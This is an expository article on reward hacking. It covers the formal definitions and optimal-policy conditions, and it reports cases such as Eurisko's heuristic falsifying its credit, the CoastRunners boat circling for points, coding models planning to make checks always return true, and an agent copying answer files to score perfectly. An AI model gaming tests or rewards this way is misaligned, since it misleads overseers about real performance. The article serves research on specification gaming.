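# Reward Hacking: When the Best Policy for the Specified Reward Is Not the Best Policy for the True Objective

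## Rewards, policies and what reward hacking means

Reward hacking occurs when a system that learns or searches by score does well on the reward its designers gave it but badly on what they wanted. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives numbers called rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Engineers train game-playing programs, robots and language models this way. Somebody has to write the rule that produces the rewards, or train a model to produce them, and the rewards seldom match the designers' purpose exactly. Reward hacking becomes possible when the behaviour that scores best is not the one that best serves that purpose.

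### States, actions and returns

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner works in a single room. Each hour, the room is in one of two *states*, dirty or clean, and the robot takes one *action*. If the floor is dirty, the robot can wait or sweep, and sweeping leaves the floor clean an hour later. If the floor is clean, the robot can wait, which leaves the floor clean, or tip out its dust bin, which makes the floor dirty again. The room starts dirty. A *reward function* R(s, a) assigns a number to each action a in each state s. Suppose the designers award 1 point for every sweep of a dirty floor and 0 for anything else, because a cheap dust sensor can count sweeps.

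Researchers call this kind of set-up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. What counts as a state varies with the system. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) note in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that the state may be the position of the dirt and furniture for a robot vacuum, or the state of the entire universe for a system acting in the wider world.

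A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the robot's action, or the probability of each action, in each state. A deterministic policy fixes one action per state. Two examples are the tidy policy, "sweep when dirty, wait when clean", and the churning policy, "sweep when dirty, tip out when clean". A stochastic policy chooses at random in at least one state. For example, the robot might sweep when the floor is dirty and toss a coin between waiting and tipping out when it is clean.

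We need a single number for each policy to compare them. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A point earned t hours from now is worth γ^t, so with γ = 0.9, a point earned now is worth 1, a point earned in an hour is worth 0.9, and a point earned in two hours is worth 0.81. The *return* is the sum of these discounted rewards over one run. The *expected return* of a policy π, written J(π), is the average return over all possible runs, weighted by their probability.

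We can also calculate the same number from the policy's *visit counts*, F(s, a), which measure how often it takes each action in each state, with later occasions discounted in the same way. Most of the mathematics of reward hacking depends on this method. The tidy robot sweeps once, at the start, and then waits forever, so its counts are 1 for sweeping and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 for waiting on a clean floor. The churning robot sweeps every second hour, so its count for sweeping is 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + … ≈ 5.26.

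| Policy | Sweep (dirty) | Wait (clean) | Tip out (clean) | Return at 1 point per sweep | Return at 1 point per clean hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Churning | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| Coin toss | 3.79 | 3.10 | 3.10 | 3.79 | 6.21 |

Each occasion t on which the robot takes action a in state s adds γ^t · R(s, a) to the return. Grouping those terms by state and action instead of by hour gives the identity that Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, build on:

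J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

Expected return is therefore a linear function of the visit counts, but not of the action probabilities. The coin-tossing robot earns 3.79 points for sweeping, not 3.13, the midpoint between 1 and 5.26. To earn 3.13, it would have to tip out with a probability of about 0.34. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the linear relationship geometrically. The visit counts of all possible policies fill a flat-sided solid whose corners are the visit counts of deterministic policies, and finding the best policy means finding the point in that solid that is farthest in the direction set by the reward function.

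An *optimal policy* is one whose expected return, J, is at least as high as that of any other available policy. There can be several, and argmax J is the set of all of them. For example, if the robot has two equally good brushes, sweeping with the left one, the right one or any random mixture of the two is optimal. At least one optimal policy is always deterministic. If the reward is the same for every action in every state, every policy is optimal.

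The KL divergence also comes up whenever engineers train a system from an existing starting point, called the reference policy. The KL divergence of one probability distribution from another is the average, over outcomes drawn from the first, of the logarithm of the first distribution's probability divided by the second's. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

### The specified reward and the true objective

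The robot's owner wants a clean floor, not many sweeps. The last column of the table gives the same three policies one point for every hour that begins with the floor clean, and their order reverses. The churning policy scores 5.26 on sweeps to the tidy policy's 1, but only 4.74 on clean hours to the tidy policy's 9. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes may make messes to clean.

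The *specified reward*, written R̂, is the reward function that engineers optimise. The *true objective*, R*, is the reward function that would express what they want. Papers usually call R̂ the proxy reward and R* the true reward. The two differ for fairly ordinary reasons.

Designers leave things out of the rewards they specify. Amodei and colleagues observe that a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way, because its reward depends on only one aspect of the surroundings. Designers cannot list in advance everything the robot should avoid damaging. A reward can also leave out places. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, imagine a city that monitors traffic speed only on its highways, to save money, and so pushes congestion into local streets.

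A specified reward can include everything relevant but give it the wrong weights. Pan and colleagues give the example of a traffic controller meant to shorten commutes and limit acceleration, which uses fuel. If the weight on acceleration is too small, R̂ covers the same concerns as R* but trades them off at a different rate.

More often, designers want something they cannot measure, so they reward something they can. Companies that run recommender systems want satisfied users but measure clicks or minutes watched. Amodei and colleagues describe an office-cleaning robot that usually cleans more when it uses more bleach. If it were rewarded for using bleach, it could pour the bleach down the drain. The robot can also check whether the office is clean only through its camera, so if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can earn the reward by not looking.

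Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *Specification gaming* that "shaping" rewards, which designers add to speed up learning, can also change which policy is optimal. In a boat race, for example, bonus targets along the course meant that circling earned more reward than finishing. The researchers also blame unstated assumptions. The designer of a traffic-routing system may assume that the routing software has no security holes, but a capable enough optimiser could find one.

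The remaining source matters most for language models. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers collect human judgements and train a *reward model* to predict them; its output then serves as R̂. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a compact way to express what goes wrong. Let q be the probability that an answer is truly acceptable and s some feature that the judges happened to favour but that has no real bearing on acceptability, such as, perhaps, length. The learned reward is then

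r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reward model is aligned with what matters. More judgements from the same people will not remove s if those people keep favouring it. And a reward model that is accurate on the answers in its training data can still be wrong on later ones, since, as Karwowski and colleagues note, optimising a policy changes which outputs the reward model has to score.

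R* is an idealisation. Nobody has the function for "a good answer" or "a well-run city", and one may not always exist. For any single behaviour that designers want, some reward function makes it optimal. But Skalse and colleagues cite a result by Abel and colleagues that standard reward functions cannot reproduce every possible ranking of policies, and a designer may also care how the second-best and bad policies are ranked.

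Experimenters work around this by using a second, better measurement in place of R*. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built small test worlds, each with a performance function that the agent never sees. Pan and colleagues trained agents on one reward function and graded them on another, which they had also written. So when the "true reward" falls in an experimental paper, it is the second measurement that has fallen. That measurement is hard to dispute in a toy world, where the experimenters decide what counts as success, but if it is a human rating or another trained model, it can also be wrong.

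### From monetary policy to machine learning

Economists met the problem first. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in past statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was writing about the money supply. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of the paper, looks back on a new approach that the British monetary authorities adopted in 1971 and found troublesome to operate. The best-known version, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

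In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) model this effect with a statistician who fits a scoring formula, such as a lender's credit score, to honest historical data and then publishes it. If the formula gives a characteristic the weight β, and shifting that characteristic by an amount a costs an applicant (c/2)a², the applicant gains βa − (c/2)a², which is largest at a = β/c. The score rises by β²/c, but the applicant is no more likely to repay. Other things being equal, applicants most manipulate the characteristics with the largest weights. In this model the statistician can correct for manipulation by lowering every score by the expected amount, but this requires knowing what each manipulation costs, and designers of rewards rarely know which manipulations exist.

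Amodei and colleagues introduced reward hacking to AI safety in 2016, when they listed it among five concrete research problems. They described it as the case where an objective has an easy solution that formally maximises it but perverts the designer's intent. They argued at length that imperfect perception, complexity and feedback loops recur across systems, so they expected hacks to recur too, rather than each being just one designer's mistake. For instance, an advertising system that shows popular ads in larger type makes those ads more popular still, until clicks no longer indicate which ads are useful.

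There was no formal definition until 2022, when Skalse and colleagues defined two reward functions as hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return on one and lowers it on the other. The definition covers what could happen under optimisation, which may not happen in a given training run.

### Neighbouring terms

*Specification gaming* is a near synonym of reward hacking. Krakovna and colleagues define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and they count both the reward and the training environment as part of the specification. Some writers also use the term "Goodharting", which Karwowski and colleagues reserve for cases where optimising the proxy at first improves the true return and then, past some point, reduces it.

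*Reward tampering* means interfering with the process that produces the reward. The churning robot does not tamper, because the dust sensor and counter that produce its points both work as designed. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, a robot that rewrote the counter would be tampering with the reward function, and one that fed the sensor false readings would be tampering with the function's input. They distinguish tampering from merely gaming a reward function. Skalse and colleagues follow the more common usage and treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They doubt that the distinction is sharp, because if the description of the state includes the counter and the sensor, a reward function could in principle penalise any interference with them. Failing to do so would be one more omission from the reward function.

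A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. This is usually called *goal misgeneralization*. In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which its only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. The reward was correct, but the training levels did not distinguish "reach the coin" from "go right". Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error.

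The specified reward distinguishes reward hacking from goal misgeneralization. In reward hacking, it stays high while the true objective suffers. In goal misgeneralization, the specified reward and the true objective are the same function, so both are low in the new situation. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show this in *Goal Misgeneralization* with an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When paired with a guide that took the wrong order, the agent kept following and accumulated negative reward, although it could observe that reward at every step. An engineer who logs the reward after deployment would notice this agent's failure but would miss the churning robot's, because that robot's reward would be high.

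One system can have both faults, and the boundary between them depends partly on definitions. If the specification includes the training environment, as Krakovna and colleagues hold, then levels that always put the coin at the far end are themselves a faulty specification. How to classify tampering is also disputed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats it as a kind of goal misgeneralization, which makes sense for an agent that was trained on a faithful reward but learned to pursue the reward signal instead of the task, and that behaves well until it gets access to the counter.

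## Reported cases of policies that satisfied the letter of a reward

The churning vacuum cleaner is hypothetical, but engineers have published dozens of real cases like it since the early 1980s. For some, we know what the designers rewarded, what they wanted, what the system did instead, and why that scored higher.

### Scores from a formula

In 1976, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began work on Eurisko, a program meant to discover new concepts and heuristics, or rules of thumb, in fields from number theory to circuit design. Every concept and heuristic had a number called Worth, between 0 and 1000, which rose when the item proved useful. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, recounts that one of the first heuristics the program produced, H59, quickly reached 999. He wanted heuristics that led to good discoveries, but H59 contributed to none. Whenever the program made a new conjecture with a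 high Worth, H59 added its name to the list of discoverers, so its Worth rose because of discoveries that other heuristics had made.

Eurisko kept generating new heuristics, and its scoring favoured one, H59, that wrote its own name into the records behind its score. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) says the heuristic "had learned how to cheat", though the process was more mechanical than that. Lenat found this hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually moved a small part of the code to where the rest of the program could not modify it. Everitt and colleagues would probably call this tampering, since H59 falsified the records.

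Eurisko also won a national tournament of a space-war game in 1981, largely by exploiting loopholes in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and staffed them with 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat was content with this because he wanted to win the tournament, not to learn about real warfare, but the dissatisfied organisers changed the rules. Whether exploiting the loophole counts as a success or a hack depends on whose purpose we take as the true objective.

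In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported trying to evolve in hardware an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regular signal. Their evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varied a set of transistor arrangements and kept those whose output signals scored best. One of the resulting circuits picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified them instead of generating a signal. The score depended only on the output, so a received signal counted as much as a generated one. Unlike a true oscillator, this circuit would presumably have failed if someone had moved the computers away.

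OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people who play try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark. The trained agent never finished the course. It circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Although the boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than it could have by completing the course normally.

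Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward, which suggests that someone added them to help the agent learn. In OpenAI's account, the points were the game's own score, and the mistake was to treat that score as a measure of how well the agent raced.

Engineers who write their own reward for a task can make a similar mistake. In an example that Krakovna and colleagues take from a 2017 paper on robot learning, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face and was much easier than picking the block up and placing it. A better reward would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue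 block, both of which are obvious in hindsight.

### Scores from human judges and reward models

In the boat-race post, OpenAI suggested that people could evaluate an agent's behaviour directly, and guessed that a very small amount of this feedback might have prevented the circling. Six months later, OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for doing this. The agent trains on the output of a "reward predictor", an early reward model (DeepMind, 2017). About 900 pieces of feedback were enough to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip.

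OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that the same method produced the camera trick. The researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, and they rewarded whatever the reward predictor scored highly. The hand hovered between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp in the flat image the human evaluators saw. The reward predictor learned from their approval to score this view highly, and hovering in the right place is easier than grasping. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues. More feedback from people looking at the same image would probably not have helped, because the evaluators were making the same mistake each time.

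Reward models for language can also favour things that nobody meant to reward. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI wanted to give its models more personality, so it built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona. The reward model scored outputs that mentioned mischievous creatures higher than similar outputs that did not. The models learned to mention them, and OpenAI then trained new models on some of those outputs, which spread the behaviour. In the formula r = αq + (1 − α)s, mentions of goblins would be part of s.

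### Code that passes the tests

Developers often reward a coding model when its program passes automatic tests, although they want a program that does the task. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker published examples of this difference from the reasoning that the company's models wrote during training. Rogero reprints several of these examples.

In one excerpt, the model's program keeps running out of time. The model writes that the tests only call the main function and check what it returns. It plans to skip the required simulation and return success immediately whenever the input is empty, and ends with "Let's hack." In another excerpt, the model plans to make one function worthless and have the function that should verify its work always return true. These shortcuts produce the few results that the tests check, so they pass where an honest program that times out would fail.

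The boat agent learned to circle over many trials, and OpenAI had to work out from its behaviour why circling earned reward. The coding model, by contrast, described the shortcut and the weakness in the tests that made it possible before using it, which makes it easier to rule out an innocent explanation, such as a programming error that happened to pass. But the excerpts were selected, so we cannot tell from them how often the models wrote code of this kind.

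### A prompt that suited its judge

Optimisation can change a model's instructions, or prompt, instead of its weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running systems in which one language model rewrites another's prompt. The system measures the results, partly with a third model acting as judge, and keeps the rewrites that score better. Most of the work involved reviewing contracts and other legal documents.

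For the compliance tasks, human reviewers had recorded whether a contract clause broke the rules, which words were at fault, and why. The system scored the AI's answers on each of these separately, with the judge deciding whether the AI's explanation meant the same as the reviewer's. Wahi wanted the AI to identify defects correctly and explain them soundly, but the judge gave heavy weight to certain stock terms. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the AI's precision in identifying defects did not change. Nothing in the history of earlier changes had pointed the optimiser towards these terms, but adding them was an easier way to raise the score than finding defects more accurately.

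The size of the jump is less certain than its cause. The compliance suites had fewer than 20 cases each, and Wahi reports single runs, although repeating an unchanged suite usually moved the result by no more than one case. None of the ten suites has a size that could produce both 23.1% and 80.0%. The first could be 3 of 13 cases and the second 12 of 15, so the two rates may come from different sets of cases. Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats the episode as evidence of exploitation, not as a controlled estimate of how true performance changes under optimisation.

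This change of policy does not by itself make the two rewards hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, because the new prompt raised the specified reward and, as far as Wahi measured, left the true objective unchanged. The clearest harm was that the system's owner would have seen a large improvement that had not happened.

Another of Wahi's incidents did harm performance on the true objective. The software that converted reviewers' comments into reference answers had a fault that marked some defective contracts as compliant. The AI correctly reported that one agreement lacked required tax clauses, but the judge followed the wrong reference answer and counted this as an error. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which improved agreement with the reference answers but made the AI worse at reviewing contracts.

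### The public list

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, maintains the best-known collection of such cases. She first published it in April 2018 with 30 examples, most of them from earlier lists by other people, and added an online form where anyone can submit more. She puts the entries in a common format and checks that each is a clear case of gaming the objective rather than just a surprising or poor solution. They range from game-playing agents to simulated walkers that exploit bugs in a physics simulator.

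Krakovna and colleagues put the total at around 60 cases in April 2020. A copy of *Specification Gaming Examples* saved in April 2024 has 74 lines, including headings, so the list had probably grown to about 70 cases by then.

Krakovna has found that people who hear about a single case tend to reply that the designer could just close the loophole. They could, and in several of the cases above they did. That reply is harder to give to 50 cases with different loopholes, each easy to overlook beforehand. Such a collection is a good reason to doubt that designers can anticipate every loophole, but it does not show that most reward functions have a serious one.

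### How much a single case can prove

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a particular reward allowed high scores for the wrong behaviour, and it usually shows what the designers had overlooked. OpenAI needed to see the boat agent circle the lagoon only once to know that the game's score was not a safe measure of racing.

These cases don't show how common reward hacking is, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing odd happened. People submit examples to Krakovna's list because they are striking, and few would write up a reward that worked. OpenAI says that imperfect but easily measured rewards often work well. Tests that count cheating over a fixed set of tasks can provide rates, at least for those tasks.

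Many hacks may also go unreported, because those that raise a score without doing anything visibly strange are hard to notice. Wahi describes an early prototype in which an optimiser was meant to make an AI judge's 1-to-5 ratings of computer code agree more closely with human ratings. The optimiser replaced the judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's answers then contained no ratings, so the software silently recorded a 3 for everything. Since the human ratings were closer to 3 than the judge's original 4s and 5s had been, the average error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92. The system selected the placeholder as the best candidate, and only a human audit caught the problem.

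The same example shows why a reported hack need not be an optimal policy. The empty guide only had to beat the guide before it. In later work on 54 code repositories, Wahi reduced the average error to 0.57 by having the judge write its reasons before its score. If that figure is comparable with the empty guide's, the empty guide was far from the best prompt available, and more optimisation could have replaced it with an honest one. Similarly, the boat agent scored 20% higher than human players, but some other way of playing might have scored higher still.

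In Wahi's early tests, the AI could read files on the computer it worked on, some of which contained the expected answers. The AI found and copied them, and scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contract-analysis cases. Without access to the files, it scored 32 out of 47 (68.1%). NIST (2025), the US standards agency, argues that such solutions undermine a test because they violate the evaluator's intent, even if the wording of the instructions allowed them.

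Copying the answers earned a perfect score, so it was an optimal policy for this specified reward. One of the 47 expected answers accidentally required the AI to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, which no sound reading of the contract would do. Any policy that scored 47 therefore had to get that contract wrong, and an honest reviewer could score at most 46.

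## The condition under which the best policies differ

In Wahi's contract test, the specified reward R̂ and the true objective R* had different optimal policies:

argmax J(R̂) ≠ argmax J(R*).

J(R̂) and J(R*) are a policy's expected returns under the two rewards. Whether the inequality holds depends on the rewards and the environment, not on how well anyone trains the policy. But each side of the inequality is a set of policies, and the two sets can differ harmlessly.

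### Comparing two sets of optimal policies

In a simplified version of OpenAI's boat race, the boat can either finish or circle at each step. Finishing earns 10 points and ends the episode. Circling earns 2 points and lets the boat choose again at the next step. The designers value finishing at 10 and circling at 0, so R̂ is correct for finishing but 2 points too high each time the boat circles.

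A policy here is just a number p, the probability of finishing at each step. With probability p the boat collects 10 points. Otherwise it collects 2 and starts again a step later, so its expected specified return J satisfies J = 10p + (1 − p)(2 + γJ), which gives

J = (10p + 2(1 − p)) / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

Replacing the 2 with 0 gives the true return.

| Policy | Specified return, γ = 0.7 | Specified return, γ = 0.8 | Specified return, γ = 0.9 | True return, γ = 0.9 |
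|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish at once (p = 1) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Toss a coin each step (p = ½) | 9.2 | 10 | 10.9 | 9.1 |
| Circle forever (p = 0) | 6.7 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

A lap earns 2 points but delays the 10 points for finishing by one step, which reduces their value by 10(1 − γ). Circling is therefore better than finishing when γ is above 0.8. For example, the delay loses only 1 point when γ = 0.9, but 3 points when γ = 0.7.

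With γ = 0.7, finishing at once is the only optimal policy for both R̂ and R*, so the two sets of optimal policies are equal. A perfect optimiser would do what the designers want, even though R̂ gives the wrong reward for every lap.

Now suppose the boat can finish in the left lane or the right lane. The designers don't care which, but R̂ gives 10 points for the left and 9 for the right. With γ still at 0.7, only finishing on the left is optimal for R̂, while finishing in either lane, or choosing between them at random, is optimal for R*. The two sets of optimal policies differ, but this doesn't harm the designers, because every policy that is optimal for R̂ is also optimal for R*.

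In the single-lane version of the boat example, if γ is 0.8, every policy earns 10 specified points. Every policy is therefore optimal for R̂, but only finishing at once is optimal for R*. The two sets of optimal policies overlap in part, and the outcome depends on how the optimiser breaks ties. The regret, or true return lost, is 0 if the boat finishes at once, 1.7 if it decides by coin toss at each step, and 10 if it circles forever. Something arbitrary, such as the order in which a program lists the actions, may break the tie. Exact ties are common when a reward leaves something out. For example, if Amodei and colleagues' box-moving robot has two equally short routes and a vase stands on one of them, both routes are optimal for a reward that depends only on the box.

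With γ = 0.9, the sets of optimal policies are disjoint. Circling forever earns 20 points and finishing earns 10, but circling is worth nothing to the designers, so the regret is 10. When no policy is optimal for both rewards, a perfect optimiser of R̂ always loses some true return, however it breaks ties. The loss may be small. If the designers valued each lap at 0.99 points, circling forever would be worth 9.9 to them, and they would lose 0.1.

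The exact condition for a harmless R̂, assuming a perfect optimiser and arbitrary tie-breaking, is therefore inclusion:

argmax J(R̂) ⊆ argmax J(R*).

The designers don't need equality. R̂ can safely distinguish between policies that they consider equally good, as it does with the lanes, but it must not give the same top score to a policy they want and one they don't. Any R̂ would be harmless if every policy were equally good for R*. If R̂ gave every policy the same score, the optimiser could return any of them.

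Some definitions of reward hacking compare the rewards instead of the policies. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, defines it by the existence of some state and action for which R̂ is much higher than R*. This condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for the optimal policies to differ. If R̂ gave 1,000 points for finishing instead of 10, it would be 990 too high, but the best policy would still be to finish at once. If R̂ gave −1 for finishing and 0 for circling, it would never be too high, but the best policy would be to circle forever.

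Even when the specified reward and the true objective have the same best policies, an optimiser that stops just short of the best can return a bad one. With γ = 0.79, circling forever earns 9.5 points and finishing earns 10, so a search that stopped at 95% of the maximum could return the circling policy, which is worthless under the true objective. Skalse and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning often converges to suboptimal policies, so their definition of a hackable pair compares any two policies, optimal or not.

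### The same condition as geometry

Because expected return is linear in visit counts, we can draw these cases. Let f be the boat's visit count for finishing and c its visit count for circling. The boat is in the race once at the start and again after each lap, with later occasions discounted by γ. It leaves each of those occasions by finishing or by circling, so f + c = 1 + γc, or

f + (1 − γ)c = 1.

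With γ = 0.9, the solutions with no negative counts form a line segment. Its two ends are finishing at once (f = 1, c = 0) and circling forever (f = 0, c = 10). The coin-tossing policy has f = c = 0.91, only one-eleventh of the way from the finishing end, because a boat that tosses a coin seldom stays in the race for long. Compared with finishing at once, the policy therefore gains one-eleventh of the 10 extra specified points and loses one-eleventh of the 10 true points.

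Karwowski and colleagues give the general version, which has one such equation for each state. The equation sets the state's total visit count equal to the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. With |S| states and |A| actions in each, the visit counts fill a solid, called a polytope, with |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. The boat has one state in which it must choose between two actions, so its polytope has one dimension. Adding a second finishing lane makes the polytope a triangle, with corners for finishing on the left, finishing on the right and circling forever.

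A reward's optimal policies are the points farthest in its direction. They form a *face*, which may be a corner, an edge, a flat side or the whole polytope. If a point partway along an edge is optimal, both ends of the edge must be too, because the return at that point is a weighted average of the returns at the ends. Finding the optimum is a linear programme, which means maximising a linear function under linear constraints.

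In the triangle, the optimal face for R* is the edge that joins the two lanes, because the designers are indifferent between them. With γ = 0.7, the optimal face for R̂ is the left-lane corner, which lies on that edge, so R̂ is harmless. With γ = 0.8, the optimal face for R̂ is the edge from the left lane to circling, which shares only the left-lane corner with the edge for R*. With γ = 0.9, the optimal face for R̂ is the circling corner, opposite the edge that the designers want. Raising γ from 0.7 to 0.9 moves the circling corner outwards, from c = 3.3 to c = 10, without changing the direction of either reward.

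Two rewards have the same optimal policies when the same face is farthest in both directions. For every policy that is optimal for R̂ to be optimal for R* too, the optimal face for R̂ only has to lie within the optimal face for R*. Because every corner belongs to a deterministic policy, it is enough to check the deterministic policies that are optimal for R̂. There can still be many of these, since 20 states with 4 actions each give about 1.1 trillion deterministic policies, although standard algorithms can find an optimal one without listing them all.

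The picture also explains why a sizeable error in the reward can do no damage while a slightly larger one does a lot. Each corner of the polytope is farthest for a whole range of directions. An error that keeps the direction within that range leaves the best policy unchanged, but one that takes it just past the edge moves the optimum to another corner, which may be far away. With γ = 0.9, if a lap earned 0.99 points, the best policy would be to finish at once. At 1.01 points, it would be to circle forever, and the true return would drop from 10 to 0.

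### Changes that leave the optimal policies alone

Some changes to a reward never affect which policies are best. For example, multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's return by that number, so the policies stay in the same order.

Adding a constant k to every reward is also safe if γ is below 1 and the process never ends, because every policy gains the same k/(1 − γ). But the boat's episode ends when it finishes, so a constant can change which policy is optimal. If γ = 0.7 and the designers add 2 points per step during the race, finishing now earns 12 points and circling forever earns 4/0.3 = 13.3, so the optimum moves from finishing to circling. If the boat kept collecting the 2 points per step after it finished, finishing would earn 16.7 and remain optimal. A constant can also repair a reward. With γ = 0.9, subtracting 2 points per step during the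 race makes finishing optimal, because finishing now earns 8 and circling earns 0.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier work on shifting rewards by a constant had missed this exception. They treat the shift as a special case of *potential-based shaping*, a kind of shaping reward that leaves the task unchanged. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

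γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that this never changes which policies are optimal. The proof is short. Over a run that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)) + …

Every term except −Φ(s₀) cancels with its neighbour. The policy does not affect the starting state, so all policies gain or lose the same amount on average. Klassen (2016) notes in lecture slides on the paper that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal too.

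If the run ends after T steps, one more term, γ^TΦ(s_T), is left uncancelled and depends on where and when the policy ended the run. The potential of every final state must therefore be zero. Müller and Kudenko add that this applies even when an engineer cuts off a training episode after a fixed number of steps. A constant shift of k went wrong for the boat because it corresponds to a potential of k/(γ − 1) in every state, including the final one, where the potential must be zero.

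The polytope also shows why potential-based shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return. For the boat with γ = 0.9, a potential of −20 for the race and 0 for the finish raises the reward for finishing by 20, to 30, and the reward for a lap by 2, to 4. Finishing at once now earns 30 and circling forever earns 40, each 20 more than before. The added rewards, 20 and 2, are 20 times the coefficients in f + 0.1c = 1. This equation holds for every policy, so every policy gains 20. In general, shaping adds multiples of the visit-count equations to the reward. It therefore changes the reward vector only in directions perpendicular to the polytope, and changing the policy cannot move the visit counts in those directions.

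The paper was motivated by a practical problem that Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described in 1998. They had rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but had not penalised it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, the bicycle loses 1 point for every move and earns 3 extra points for every move towards the goal. Moving forward and then back therefore gains 1 point overall, and the bicycle can repeat this forever. With a potential that rises by 3 at each step towards the goal, the bicycle loses 3 extra points when it moves back, so it no longer gains from the round trip. The CoastRunners targets had the same fault, since the boat could collect points and return to where it had started.

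Shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, but it can change how easily a program learns them. Müller and Kudenko tested this on a 25-by-25 grid that an agent had to cross from corner to opposite corner. They set the potential of each square to the best return available from it, which is about the most helpful potential possible. The agent learned quickly when its initial estimates of each action's value were near zero. When the estimates all started at 1, or all at −1, it had not converged after 100,000 training steps.

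Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: any other addition to the reward changes the optimal policy in some environment. The designers of a particular system have more freedom, because they need the optimal policies to agree only in their own environment. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the exact condition for this. R̂ and R* have the same optimal actions in every state if and only if we can assign a number Ψ(s) to each state such that, for every action a,

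E[R̂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is optimal for R*. E stands for the average over the states that may follow. Ψ(s) is the best specified return available from s, so the condition requires that the actions that achieve it are the ones the designers want. For inclusion instead of equality, at least one action in each state must achieve it, and every action that does must be optimal for R*.

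For the boat, let finishing earn x points and a lap earn y. Once the race is over, Ψ is 0. During the race, it must equal x, because finishing is the action that the designers want. A lap must then fall short, so y + γx < x, or

y < (1 − γ)x.

With 10 points for finishing, a lap can safely earn anything below 3 points when γ = 0.7, below 1 when γ = 0.9 and below 0.1 when γ = 0.99. The more weight training gives to distant rewards, the smaller the reward for circling must be.

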